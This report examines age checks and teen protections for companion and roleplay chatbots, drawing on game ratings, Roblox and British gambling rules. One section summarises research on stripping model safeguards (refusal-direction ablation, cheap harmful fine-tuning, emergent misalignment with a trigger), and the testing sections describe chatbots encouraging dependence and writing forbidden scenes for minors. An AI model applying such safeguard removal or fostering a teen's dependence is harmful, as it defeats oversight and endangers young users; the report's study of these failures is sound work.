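This gives Apple and Google another role in people's private lives, since a request for the signal can reveal which age-restricted apps someone uses. Every developer whose app receives the signal also learns whether a user is a child, including developers who would misuse the information. If the age bracket comes from a birth date that someone typed during setup, the user gives up little privacy, but the date is no more reliable than any other typed date.

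### Adults who can't prove their age

Adults without identity documents may be unable to pass an age check, a problem Preneel raises for refugees and migrants. Identity Week reports that Denmark's AltID is open only to people who already have the national digital login and a Danish personal number. Adults who have a passport but no suitable smartphone may also be excluded. The Commission decided not to exclude older phones that lack secure storage, even though allowing them makes proofs easier to copy.

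Young adults without documents are the most likely to be wrongly locked out. If a service requires a second check for anyone who looks under 25, even the best face software will send about 90% of 20-year-olds to that check. If 5% of 20-year-olds had nothing the second check accepts (an invented figure), the service would wrongly lock out about 45 of every 1,000 who wanted to use a roleplay app. The burden will be heavier for groups whose ages the software tends to underestimate.

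A company can exclude fewer adults by accepting other proof of age, such as a credit card, from those who have no passport. But each additional kind of proof is another that minors can borrow, so the company has to check every kind carefully.

### Adults who would rather leave

Many adults who could prove their age refuse to, if the Woodhull Freedom Foundation's figures for pornography sites are any guide. No comparable figure seems to exist for companion chatbots. People who have told a chatbot about an affair or an illness may be more reluctant to prove their age, though subscribers may object less because they have already given the company their card details.

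A private age check might persuade some users to stay, but only if they believe it is private. Few can inspect a zero-knowledge proof to confirm that. Most people will see little difference between a request from the EU app and one from a careless startup, and each well-publicized data theft makes both harder to trust.

People who leave stricter platforms may end up with less privacy. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that as the most popular companion platforms became stricter, banned users were turning to uncensored alternatives. Seewa AI is one of dozens of small apps in this market. An adult who switches to one of these apps to avoid showing a license keeps her name out of one company's files, but she may be giving her conversations to a developer who can read them all.

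## What do game ratings and play limits teach?

Most video games are sold with an age label instead of an age check. Labelling doesn't require anyone to collect face images or identity documents, but a label protects a child only if it is accurate and a shop, a device or a parent enforces it. American shops became good at refusing to sell adult games to children, but labels on mobile games are often missing or wrong. South Korea and China also placed night-time and weekly limits on children's play, with little measurable effect. Roleplay chatbots are harder to label than games because their content is written during the conversation.

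### Who rates a game, and how

The American games industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994. Its ratings run from Everyone to Mature (17 and over) and Adults Only. For a boxed game, according to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher fills in a questionnaire and supplies a video showing typical play and the most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating. Publishers must also disclose relevant material that is on the disc but locked so that players can't reach it, and they can be fined up to $1 million for hiding content.

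ESRB's raters don't play a game before release because, according to ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, many games last 50 hours or more and players can take the same game in many different directions. After release, testers play many games to check that the publisher disclosed everything.

Pan-European Game Information (PEGI) rates games in most of Europe for ages 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18. Its raters, at one Dutch and one British organization, play the games, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026). But PEGI now issues about 1,500 licenses a day, about as many as it used to issue in a year.

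Raters can't examine games at that speed, so most downloads go through the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which ESRB and PEGI helped found. A developer answers a questionnaire in an app store's submission system, and software immediately issues a rating for each region. IARC's *FAQs* confirms that nobody reviews the product before release. Raters monitor the ratings and correct mistakes later.

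Enforcement falls mainly to whoever sells the game. ESRB ratings are legally voluntary, but the console makers and many retailers won't carry a game without one. Some European countries have written PEGI's ratings into law. Apple has its own rating system, and Steam, the PC game store, lets publishers decide whether to show a PEGI rating.

### Undercover children in the shops

In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began sending children into shops to buy Mature-rated games without a parent. Shops turned away only 16% of them in the first round, according to Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*. The share who bought a game then fell to 69% in 2003 and 42% in a later round, according to the FTC. The FTC (2009) reported a figure of 20% to Congress, and it published a figure of 13% in 2013.

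The FTC named the chains it tested. In its 2009 report, GameStop and Target sold to about one child in ten, while Toys "R" Us sold to 44%. Most of the retailers also belonged to an ESRB council that ran its own undercover audits twice a year. The results can't separate the effects of publicity and the audits, but shops that expect testers have a good reason to train their staff.

These figures are more than a decade old, and they come from stores, where a clerk could look at the buyer and ask for a license. The method would still suit chatbots. A regulator could have testers open accounts as teenagers every year and publish each company's name and failure rate.

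### Labels in the app stores

App stores have no clerk to check ages, and many of their age ratings are wrong. Since September 2024, Australia has required a rating of at least 15 for games with loot boxes (paid packages whose contents the player learns only after buying) and 18 for simulated gambling. A year later, the University of Sydney's *Kids exposed* (2025) reported that 20% of the top 100 games on Apple's store and 48% on Google's had the wrong rating. Among the 31 highest-earning mobile games, 58% showed four different ages across places such as the two stores and the game's own terms of service. The maximum fine was about $6,000, and many of the top games earn millions of dollars a day.

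Many parents use game ratings, but they don't always follow them. PEGI (2026) surveyed 5,114 European parents of children who play games, and about 80% recognized its labels. Of those, half said they always followed the labels when buying a game (roughly four in ten of all the parents), and another quarter said they used them but sometimes overruled them. Three-quarters of all the parents wanted to make the final decision about what their child could play. The parents were describing their own behavior to the organization that issues the labels, so real use is probably lower.

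A parent who lets a child play a war game despite its age rating knows roughly what the child will see, but she would have to guess what a roleplay chatbot would say.

### Chat, user-made games and loot boxes

Game ratings began as descriptions of violence, sex and bad language. Online games added risks that depend on other players or on how the company makes money, and rating bodies at first disclosed these in notes separate from the age rating. ESRB's *Rating Categories* lists "Users Interact" and in-game purchases as interactive elements, which don't influence the age rating. A game can therefore be rated Everyone even if it exposes children to unfiltered messages from strangers.

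User-made games make rating much more work. PEGI counts tens of thousands of games on console stores and several million on platforms where users build their own, such as Roblox. Roleplay services built on user-made characters have the same problem.

Researchers have studied loot boxes most closely, and much of the work comes from one legal scholar, Leon Xiao, who mostly checked the highest-earning iPhone games country by country. The results point the same way for voluntary labels, industry promises and an outright ban:

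- ESRB, PEGI and IARC introduced a warning label for loot boxes. Xiao (2023), in *Beneath the label*, found that 71.0% of popular Google Play games with loot boxes didn't show it, largely because IARC required it only for games submitted after February 2022.
- Smaller stores did better, but unevenly. *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels* (2023) gives compliance rates of 89.1% for Microsoft, 70.3% for Sony, 54.2% for Nintendo and 7.1% for the Epic Games Store.
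- British companies promised to get parents' consent before selling loot boxes to under-18s. None of the 100 top-earning iPhone games did, according to a research summary from the Royal Society (2025). Researchers reported the offenders to the trade body and the government, and more than six months later neither had taken enforcement action.
- Belgium's gambling regulator declared paid loot boxes illegal without a license and threatened prosecution. Xiao, in *Breaking Ban*, found that 82.0% of the top 100 games still made money from random rewards, including 80.2% of those rated suitable from age 12.

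Xiao thinks Belgium's ban on loot boxes probably protected players of particular games made by well-known companies, which withdrew their loot boxes. But he warns that an unenforced ban gives parents false confidence and leaves the market to companies that ignore it. Similarly, pornography sites that checked ages lost visitors to sites that didn't.

### PEGI rates the features

In June 2026, PEGI began using such features to set the age rating itself. The table combines the thresholds reported in VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) with details from MediaWrites, a law firm's blog.

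| Feature of the game | Lowest possible PEGI rating |
|---|---|
| Rewards for coming back, such as daily quests | 7 |
| Loss of status or items if the player stays away | 12 |
| Offers limited by time or quantity | 12, or 7 if spending is off until a parent allows it |
| Paid random items | 16, and 18 in some cases |
| Chat with no way to block or report anyone | 18 |
| Tradable crypto items needed to play | 18 |

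PEGI applied the loot box rule to existing digital-only games in October, which moved *EA Sports FC* and *Pokémon Go* up to 16. It can't do the same with the rule on pressure to keep playing, because its records don't show which older games use such pressure.

The evidence behind the thresholds is thin in places. Academics told PEGI there was no hard proof that loot boxes cause harm or lead to gambling, but PEGI still chose a rating of 16. Few developers have made their designs safer in return for a lower rating. Germany's rating body introduced a similar incentive earlier, but developers evidently valued the sales more than a lower rating, since only one game in two years earned one by turning spending off by default, according to notes by Better Internet for Kids.

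### South Korea's shutdown and China's playtime limits

Two governments went beyond labels and restricted when children could play. From November 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Companies enforced the rule using the national identity number users gave at registration, so a child who knew a parent's number could keep playing after midnight. Lee, Kim and Hong (2017), in *Ex-Post Evaluation of Illegalizing Juvenile Online Game After Midnight*, estimated that the law had no meaningful effect on internet use and added about a minute and a half of sleep.

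The law also had the side effect of making *Minecraft*, a building game popular with children, adults-only in South Korea in 2021. Microsoft had moved the game to an account system that it restricted to adults there instead of building a night-time block for minors. The government announced the law's repeal that August, and the repeal took effect at the start of 2022. Parents could still ask companies to block their child at chosen hours.

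China's limits are much stricter. A 2019 rule allowed under-18s 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays. Since 2021 they have been allowed to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023, *Nature Human Behaviour*) tested the 2019 rule using records of more than seven billion hours of play in China from a company whose software many games run on. They found no fall in heavy play, meaning more than four hours a day on six days a week. After the rule, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week, an increase the researchers had decided in advance to treat as too small to matter. An analysis of the 2021 rule gave no better result.

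The study's main limit is that its records didn't include players' ages. If a tenth of the heavy players were minors and the rule stopped all of them, total heavy play would have fallen by only a tenth, and a small rise among adults could have hidden that. The data also covered only one segment of the industry, and the researchers couldn't tell whether each game in it enforced the rule. The result is good evidence against a large drop in heavy play overall, but weaker evidence about children.

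Later work suggests that companies mostly comply with the rules and that some children get round them. In *Video game age rating, age assurance, and identity verification in Mainland China*, Xiao, Xiong and Huang (2025) tried to open accounts in the 100 highest-earning iPhone games there. Of these, 95 required identity verification, but the researchers found the process easy to circumvent. They describe the research on the benefits of time limits as conflicting.

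California will soon try a similar approach with chatbots, as SB 1119 sets default time limits for minors. A child who has used up the time on one app can open another or borrow an account. China had a national identity system and near-universal checks to prevent this, and a California roleplay company will have neither. But parents can change California's limits, so they may have less reason to lend a child their own account.

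### Roblox sorts its users by age

Roblox has gone further than most game companies in separating age groups. In January 2026 it began requiring an age check, usually a face scan, for anyone who wanted to chat. It sorts users into six age bands, from under 9 to 21 and over, and lets them chat mainly with people in their own band or a neighboring one. By June it had added age-gated account tiers worldwide, according to *Roblox rolls out its new age-gated account tiers globally* (Bonk, 2026). *Roblox Rolls Out Facial Age Verification for Young Users* (Abrahamson, 2026) reports that the company was facing lawsuits and investigations over allegations that predators had reached children on the platform.

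Face software has to be more accurate to sort users into narrow age bands than to run an adults-only gate. An error of two years in either direction takes a 14-year-old out of the band for ages 13 to 15, and many algorithms are wrong by more than that on average. A buffer can't help, because there is a band on each side. If a chatbot company mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult gets a more restricted chatbot, but the same mistake on Roblox may put an adult in a chat with children.

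Some of this has apparently happened on Roblox. CaraComp's *Roblox Age Verification Face* (2026) cites reports that the software put both adults and minors in the wrong age groups and that people sold verified logins for about $4. CaraComp sells face recognition and gives no error rate, so this shows only that the problems exist, not how common they are. Roblox acknowledged in January that some parents had completed the age check for their children, which put the children in the oldest age group.

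According to *Roblox vows to make changes* (Moon, 2026), Australia's online safety regulator found in August that adults could still contact children on Roblox, years after the company first promised to prevent it. An adult might get through because of a wrong age estimate, a bought login or a feature that the check doesn't cover. Better face software would fix only the first of these.

### Rating a story that nobody has written

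A game rating depends on the publisher showing raters the worst scene. Players can take many paths through a game, but the developer made every scene in advance and can record it on video. The maker of a roleplay chatbot can't show raters every scene, because a scene doesn't exist until a user asks for it. The closest equivalent to locked content on a game disc is whatever the model could write if a user got past its filters, and no one can list all of that.

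A rating body would have to judge something else, such as the character's description, which is short and fixed. An openly seductive vampire would get an 18 rating, but the captain's description would be rated suitable for all ages. Users also make so many characters that the service would have to rely on their creators' answers to a questionnaire, the method that has worked badly for mobile games.

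Another possibility is to rate what the company permits. ESRB already does this for apps whose content it can't see in advance. A social media app usually gets a Teen rating if its guidelines prohibit nudity and most graphic violence, and a Mature rating if they allow either. Dating apps are Mature at a minimum, and a streaming app that gives access to pornography is Adults Only. By the same standard, a chatbot that permits explicit scenes would be Adults Only even if most of its conversations were innocent. This method is simple and its ratings are hard to dispute, but it assumes that the company enforces its rules. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) describes chatbots that could estimate a user's age yet did nothing when they identified a child, contrary to their makers' policies.

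PEGI's new criteria suggest a way to rate attachment. A rater can check a companion's design for memory between sessions, messages meant to bring the user back, or an affection score like Ani's. If the score fell whenever the user stayed away, PEGI's rule for games would require a rating of at least 12. That seems low for a companion, because PEGI wrote the rule for losses such as a sword or a broken streak, and a 13-year-old may take a reproach from a "girlfriend" much harder. California's SB 1119 is stricter about memory, which it switches off by default for everyone under 18.

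The most direct approach is to test how the chatbot behaves. Raters would hold many conversations while posing as users of different ages, and count how often it wrote something unsuitable. The difficulty is that rare failures need a great many tests. If *n* independent conversations produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence:

- 300 clean conversations rule out a rate above about 1%.
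- 30,000 rule out a rate above about 0.01%.

On a service where minors hold a million conversations a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day, and 0.01% would mean 100. Both calculations assume that the testers talk as children do, and the result applies only to the model they tested. A game's publisher must submit new downloadable content if it goes beyond the original rating, but a chatbot company can replace the model overnight without changing anything the user sees.

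These methods work best together. A chatbot's rules and features could set the minimum age, since a rater can check them easily, and tests could then raise it if the chatbot broke its own rules. The chatbot would have to be retested whenever its model changed.

### How app stores rate companions now

An AI companion app's age rating rests largely on its developer's own answers. Apple tells developers to take AI assistants and chatbots into account when they fill in its rating questionnaire, according to App Developer Magazine's *Apple age rating update*. ESRB's published criteria for apps other than games cover social media, streaming, promotional, educational and news apps, but have no category for chatbots.

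Those ratings have been badly wrong. When xAI added Ani to Grok, Apple's store listed the app as suitable from age 12. Megan Garcia's complaint alleges that Character.AI had the same rating until about July 2024, when the company raised it to 17. Her son had died that February, aged 14, so a parent who checked the rating while he was using the app would have seen it listed as suitable for his age.

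Even a correct rating stops a download only if someone has set up parental controls or the phone has the child's real age. It has no effect on a companion the child opens in a web browser, where most services need no rating.

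## Can one company keep a teen version and an adult version apart?

A company that knew every user's age would still have to make its chatbot behave differently for teens and adults. Tests of ChatGPT for Teens suggest that a company can block explicit sexual roleplay for known minors quite reliably. Violent scenes, partner-like talk and poor responses to a crisis are much harder to prevent. In the adult version, a model trained to write lawful erotica may also write material that the company forbids for everyone.

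### Four ways to run two sets of rules

Companies rarely build a second chatbot for teenagers. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of prompts, classifiers, settings and interface features, not a separate app or model. OpenAI turns these on for users it knows or suspects are teenagers.

The simplest method is to insert an instruction before the user's first message, hidden from the user, such as a note that the user is 15 and that romantic scenes are off limits. The model reads this instruction and the conversation each time it writes a reply. The company can change the rule in minutes, but everything else the model reads also influences its replies. After two hours of roleplay, a 50-word instruction may be followed by 30,000 words of story and a description of a character as a shameless flirt.

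Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired behavior, makes it harder for users to talk a model out of a rule. A company can fine-tune a separate model for minors, as Character.AI did in December 2024, or teach one model both sets of rules, as OpenAI does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, explains that the company built its under-18 rules into the later stages of training. The model should apply them whenever it receives a signal that the user is a minor. But fine-tuning works best in situations that resemble the training examples, so it may work less well in a long, strange story unlike any of them.

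A classifier is a second program that reads messages and sorts them into categories such as "sexual" or "safe". It can stop a request before the model answers, or a reply before the user reads it. The story is less likely to influence it because it isn't playing a character, but it needs a clear definition of what to block. OpenAI, which offers safety policies for other developers to use with classifiers, says writing those definitions is one of the developers' biggest challenges. A classifier that reads one message at a time will miss a scene that is sexual only in context. If the company makes the classifier stricter, it starts blocking questions about puberty.

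The last and most dependable method is to remove a feature or a set of characters from the teen version, as Character.AI did when it banned minors from open-ended chat. Removing only the romantic characters is less effective because a user can steer an innocent character into a love scene.

Companies usually combine these methods. Suppose a model breaks the teen rules in 2% of difficult cases and a classifier misses 10% of forbidden replies. If the two fail independently, a teenager would read something forbidden in 0.2% of those cases. In practice both are likely to miss the same euphemisms, so the true figure would be higher.

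### Why long stories are harder

A language model tends to continue in the style of its input. If it writes one slightly romantic reply, that reply becomes part of the input for the next. A story can therefore drift past the limit in steps that each look harmless.

Length also multiplies small error rates. If each reply has a probability *p* of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one failure in *n* replies is:

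1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one in 1,000 replies is a failure, a teenager who reads 500 replies has a 39% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 5%. Real failures probably cluster, because a story that has produced one failure is likely to produce another. The share of teenagers who see a failure would then be lower than these percentages, but those who saw one would see several.

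Old conversations can also carry adult content into the teen version. Suppose a company discovers that a user is 15 and moves her to the teen version halfway through a romance roleplay. If she reopens the chat, the model's input still includes the earlier love scenes, and its next reply has to depart from them. Starting a new conversation would be safer, though she would lose a story she cared about.

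### Testing ChatGPT as a teenager

The most detailed public test of a teen version is the institute's October 2026 assessment of ChatGPT. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after it. They gave an age between 13 and 17 for most of their accounts, so the results mainly measure how the teen version behaves once age is known. They linked some accounts to a parent's account and used both free and paid versions.

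On sexual roleplay, the restrictions held. ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual roleplay prompt in the test, both before and after the launch.

ChatGPT was less consistent about violence. OpenAI's rules forbid first-person violent roleplay with minors even when it isn't graphic. When testers asked for a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT declined, then began narrating the scene in the next sentence. It also played a father protecting his daughter during a shooting at a carnival, after promising to keep the violence non-graphic. Many novels for teenagers contain worse, so these examples are better evidence of unreliable enforcement than of serious harm.

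ChatGPT also allowed romance when it was implied. It turned down "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as a partner would. The second message assumes a relationship without being openly romantic, as do most messages in a long roleplay.

Bonifacic counts five key areas of failure. The institute's own summary describes these problems:

- Parental alerts were rare. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, for between five minutes and an hour, and no parent account received an alert. Weeks of testing on older accounts produced four.
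- ChatGPT often failed to direct a teenager in crisis to help.
- It still talked like a friend. It named a favorite color, and when a tester mentioned friends who worried about how much she used it, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."
- The study features were easy to escape. A teenager could choose "Show me the answer", or delete a short tag from the message box to leave the study hours a parent had set.
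- Testers who registered as adults stayed in the adult version, even after saying they were 13.

For the crisis tests, three psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that called for a referral to help. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies included each kind of help on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
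| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT got better at referring teenagers to an adult, but it named a hotline less often. On prompts about depression, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. The institute's reviewers still judged much of the advice clinically sound, and ChatGPT generally didn't provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food.

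The comparison can't show that the teen version caused these changes. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's models on August 6, during the first round of tests, and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, during the second. The institute acknowledges that a change of model could explain some of the difference. It didn't test voice or group chats, or measure how closely its reviewers agreed.

OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests didn't reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI also told the institute that a parent's account must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. Some test accounts had been linked for less time, which weakens the result, but others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

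Robbie Torney, who runs AI programs at Common Sense Media, thinks parents will assume the new version differs more from the old one than it does. He told Harrison Dupré (2026) that the real extent of the difference is "not going to be apparent to a parent" (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

ChatGPT is also an easier case than a permissive roleplay product. OpenAI doesn't offer erotica to adults, so its teen version only has to be somewhat stricter than an adult version that already refuses explicit scenes. A company that had trained its model to write such scenes well would have to suppress that skill for minors.

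### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI began publishing under-18 test results on August 6, 2026. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports scores for two models, Sol and the smaller Luna. The company has each model reply to difficult conversations based on real use, then checks whether the replies break the rules for teenagers. A score of 0.984 means 98.4% of replies were acceptable.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
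|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Sexual content | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Gore | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Eating disorders | 0.808 | 0.810 |

OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the scores don't estimate how often ChatGPT fails a typical teenager. They are more useful for comparing categories and models. Like the outside testers, OpenAI found that its models did well on sexual content. The models scored about as high on self-harm and lowest on eating disorders. OpenAI's and the institute's findings differ more on emotional dependence, perhaps because OpenAI counts only replies that break its policy, while the institute also objected to phrases such as "I'm glad you told me".

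Newer models don't always do better. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, but GPT-6 Luna scored 0.904 on sexual content, against 0.984 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On 1,000 difficult conversations, that would mean 96 unacceptable replies instead of 16. OpenAI warns that its test sets and graders change from one system card to the next, so those changes may explain part of the gap. A classifier might also catch many of the extra failures before a teenager saw them. Still, a parent whose child uses the same app under the same settings couldn't notice the change.

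OpenAI has kept up the practice. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, both include under-18 sections. This is valuable because every new model can undo an earlier improvement.

OpenAI's standard tests grade only the last reply in a conversation. The August card also includes simulated long conversations in which every reply counts, but they cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A model could do well on all of these tests and still drift into a love scene after three hours of roleplay.

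### Character.AI, Meta AI and Grok

Character.AI's separate model for minors did badly in an outside test. In 2025 two child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adult researchers talk to 50 of its characters from accounts registered to children. In 50 hours they recorded 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation. Both groups campaign against such products. They also didn't test adult accounts, so the results don't measure how much milder the teen model was. But the company had designed that model for minors and knew the accounts were registered to children. It announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors less than two months later.

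Some of Meta's rules were themselves at fault. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots had joined in sexual roleplay with test users who said they were underage. That August, Reuters reported that the company's internal guidelines had allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Even a model that followed such guidelines perfectly would not be safe for teens. In a separate test of mental-health support, Common Sense Media (2025) found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini consistently failed to recognize conditions that affect young people.

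xAI's Grok offered a Kids Mode. Common Sense Media judged Grok unsafe for teenagers in January 2026, after its testers found that the mode didn't reliably keep out sexual and violent language.

These tests used different prompts and definitions of harm, so their results can't be used to rank the companies. Still, they suggest that the products built around characters and companionship had more trouble blocking sexual content than ChatGPT, which also refused to produce it for adults.

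### How permission spreads

The adult version also needs limits. OpenAI's models began to write scenes of incest and bestiality after training on sexual material. The Financial Times's reporting on adult mode doesn't explain why, but research on language models suggests several possible causes.

Training a model to refuse erotica less often could also weaken its other refusals, because different kinds of refusal share an internal mechanism. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open models and found, in each, one pattern of internal activity that was present when the model refused harmful requests. When the researchers erased that pattern, the model stopped refusing many kinds of requests.

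It doesn't take much training to remove a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. Even ordinary, harmless training data weakened the safeguards somewhat.

Training can also change a model's behavior more broadly than its makers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user had asked for flawed code for a class. It seems to have depended more on what the training implied about the model's character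 than on the code itself.

In the same study, researchers trained another model to write flawed code only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt, and the model then gave malicious answers almost only when the marker was present. This is encouraging for separating the two versions, because an age signal could similarly confine permissive behavior to adults' conversations. But within the adult version, permission to write lawful sex scenes could still lead the model to write scenes the company forbids.

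None of these experiments used erotica. OpenAI's August system card is more relevant because it reports separate scores for several models on sexual content that OpenAI's general rules forbid and on sexual content involving minors.

| Model | Sexual | Sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.888 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.989 | 0.991 |
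| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.970 | 0.939 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.914 | 0.922 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.974 | 0.966 |

The two scores rise or fall together from each row to the next. Six models are too few to prove a link, and OpenAI may have worked on both categories at once. But we would expect this pattern if a model's caution about sex in general also governs its caution about children. That would be a serious problem for a permissive product, which has to be less cautious about sex in general while staying as cautious as possible about children.

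Filtering the training data only partly helps. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in its data, including sexual content involving minors. But a model that has learned to write love scenes and to write about children can combine the two even if its training data contained no examples. Much of the protection therefore has to come from classifiers that run while the model is in use. OpenAI added another such safeguard to stop graphic erotica from reaching users after Sol scored worse than its predecessor on sexual content.

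### What remains illegal for adults

Writing a scene about a crime isn't necessarily illegal. Incest is illegal in most American states, but ordinary bookshops sell novels about it. Much of what a company would want to filter is therefore up to its own policy rather than the law.

American law bans sexual images of real children and computer-generated images of children that look real. A written story can also be illegal if it is obscene, meaning it appeals to a degrading interest in sex, is patently offensive and lacks serious value. Prosecutors have won convictions for written stories of child sexual abuse with no images involved. Canada's law against child sexual abuse material explicitly covers some writing.

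In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 also makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated images. A permissive product that makes pictures therefore needs to detect when a character depicts a real person, such as a user's neighbor.

In roleplay, the hard part is working out a character's age. A user may write that a character is 19 and then mention her eighth-grade homework or her babysitter. A classifier that looks for a stated age would pass the scene. Verifying the user's age doesn't help, because it doesn't establish the character's age. Tools that match images against a database of known abuse images don't help either, because the model writes each scene afresh.

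### If it's safer for teenagers, why not for everyone?

On the day OpenAI launched its teen version, the technology writer Mike Elgan called it an admission of guilt. He argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) that the company knows which features are harmful, can switch them off at will and keeps them for adults because they are profitable.

The usual reply is that adults may take risks that society doesn't let children take. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI described its looser rules on sexual and violent content as a move away from "AI paternalism". Restrictions also take more away from adults than from children. A rule against violent roleplay takes little from most 13-year-olds, but it could make a chatbot useless to a crime novelist. The Youth AI Safety Institute has criticized ChatGPT for Teens but considers separate versions for minors the right direction.

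This reply is convincing for erotica and violent fiction, which adults ask for and can recognize, but much weaker for features that nobody requests. Few adults would choose a chatbot that discourages them from seeing friends or leaves out a hotline number when they are suicidal. OpenAI partly concedes this in its own rules, under which GPT-6 Astra shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company also announced some limits on discussing weapons and past attacks that apply "regardless of a user's age".

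Elgan's claim that OpenAI can switch off the harms at will also looks too strong, because the teen version still often talked like a friend. But a company could test how much adults value the looser rules by letting any adult turn on each teen protection separately. An adult could then turn off the flattery, for example, without losing the explicit scenes.

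## What does gambling regulation teach about protecting adults?

An online gambling company in Great Britain must confirm that a customer is an adult before taking a bet. It must also watch for signs of harm, cap the stakes on slot games and turn away anyone who has asked to be barred. Few children seem to gamble on the sites these rules cover. Adults are harder to protect. Optional tools, such as spending limits that gamblers set for themselves, have done little in trials. Compulsory limits look more promising but have had fewer good tests.

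### Identity before the first bet

The minimum age for most gambling in Britain is 18, according to *Gambling and young people*, a guide from the regulator, the Gambling Commission. Since 2019 an online company has had to confirm a customer's name, address and date of birth before letting them gamble. It usually matches these details against records such as a credit file, so most adults don't have to photograph a document. In person, staff must check the age of anyone who looks under 25, a threshold the Commission raised from 21.

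The online check establishes the customer's identity as well as their age. Much of what the regulator later does to protect adults depends on knowing that identity.

The Commission surveys schoolchildren about gambling every year. In 2026, 3,867 pupils aged 11 to 17 filled in an online questionnaire in class. *Fewer British Teenagers Are Gambling With Their Own Money, UKGC Survey Finds* (Mullan, 2026) reports that 26% had spent their own money on gambling in the past year, but only 5% had spent it on anything with an age limit.

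| Activity in the past year | Share of pupils aged 11–17 |
|---|---|
| Arcade machines, such as penny pushers and claw grabs | 19% |
| Bets with friends or family | 11% |
| Cards for money | 5% |
| Any online gambling | 7% |
| A bet on a betting website or app | 3% |
| A game on a casino website | 3% |

The online figures don't separate licensed sites from unlicensed ones. So if the answers are accurate, at most about 3% of pupils had played on a licensed casino site, and probably fewer.

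Among pupils who had bet or played casino games, bingo or esports online, 29% had used a parent's account with permission and 8% without it. But in the previous year's survey, the Gambling Commission's *Young People and Gambling 2025* (2025), 64% of this group said they had done neither. Most had therefore got in some other way, perhaps through an older friend, an unlicensed site or a licensed one that failed to check properly. Rhodes (2026) acknowledges in *Financial risk assessments update* that, when the Commission piloted a new financial check, it found licensed companies that hadn't properly verified the age or identity of some of their highest-spending customers.

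Answers given in a classroom aren't wholly reliable. Some pupils said an advertisement had prompted them to gamble but reported no gambling elsewhere in the questionnaire. *Fact or fantasy?* (Bjoerck, 2026) describes analysts' doubts about the survey and reports that 74% of pupils had never gambled, although the survey also found that 55% had some experience of gambling. The 74% are most likely the pupils who hadn't spent their own money on gambling in the past year, since the other 26% had done so.

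However, Public Health Wales' *More than one in five year 11 boys in Wales report gambling* (2026) reports that a survey found a significant rise in gambling among boys aged 15 and 16, more than a fifth of whom had spent their own money on it in the past week. The rise doesn't show that licensed sites are letting in more boys, because boys can also bet with one another.

Even so, the British age gate appears to keep most children off adult gambling sites. A child who gambles needs a way to pay and an account to receive any winnings, which gives the company several chances to notice a problem. A roleplay service would lack this advantage.

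### Barring yourself from every site

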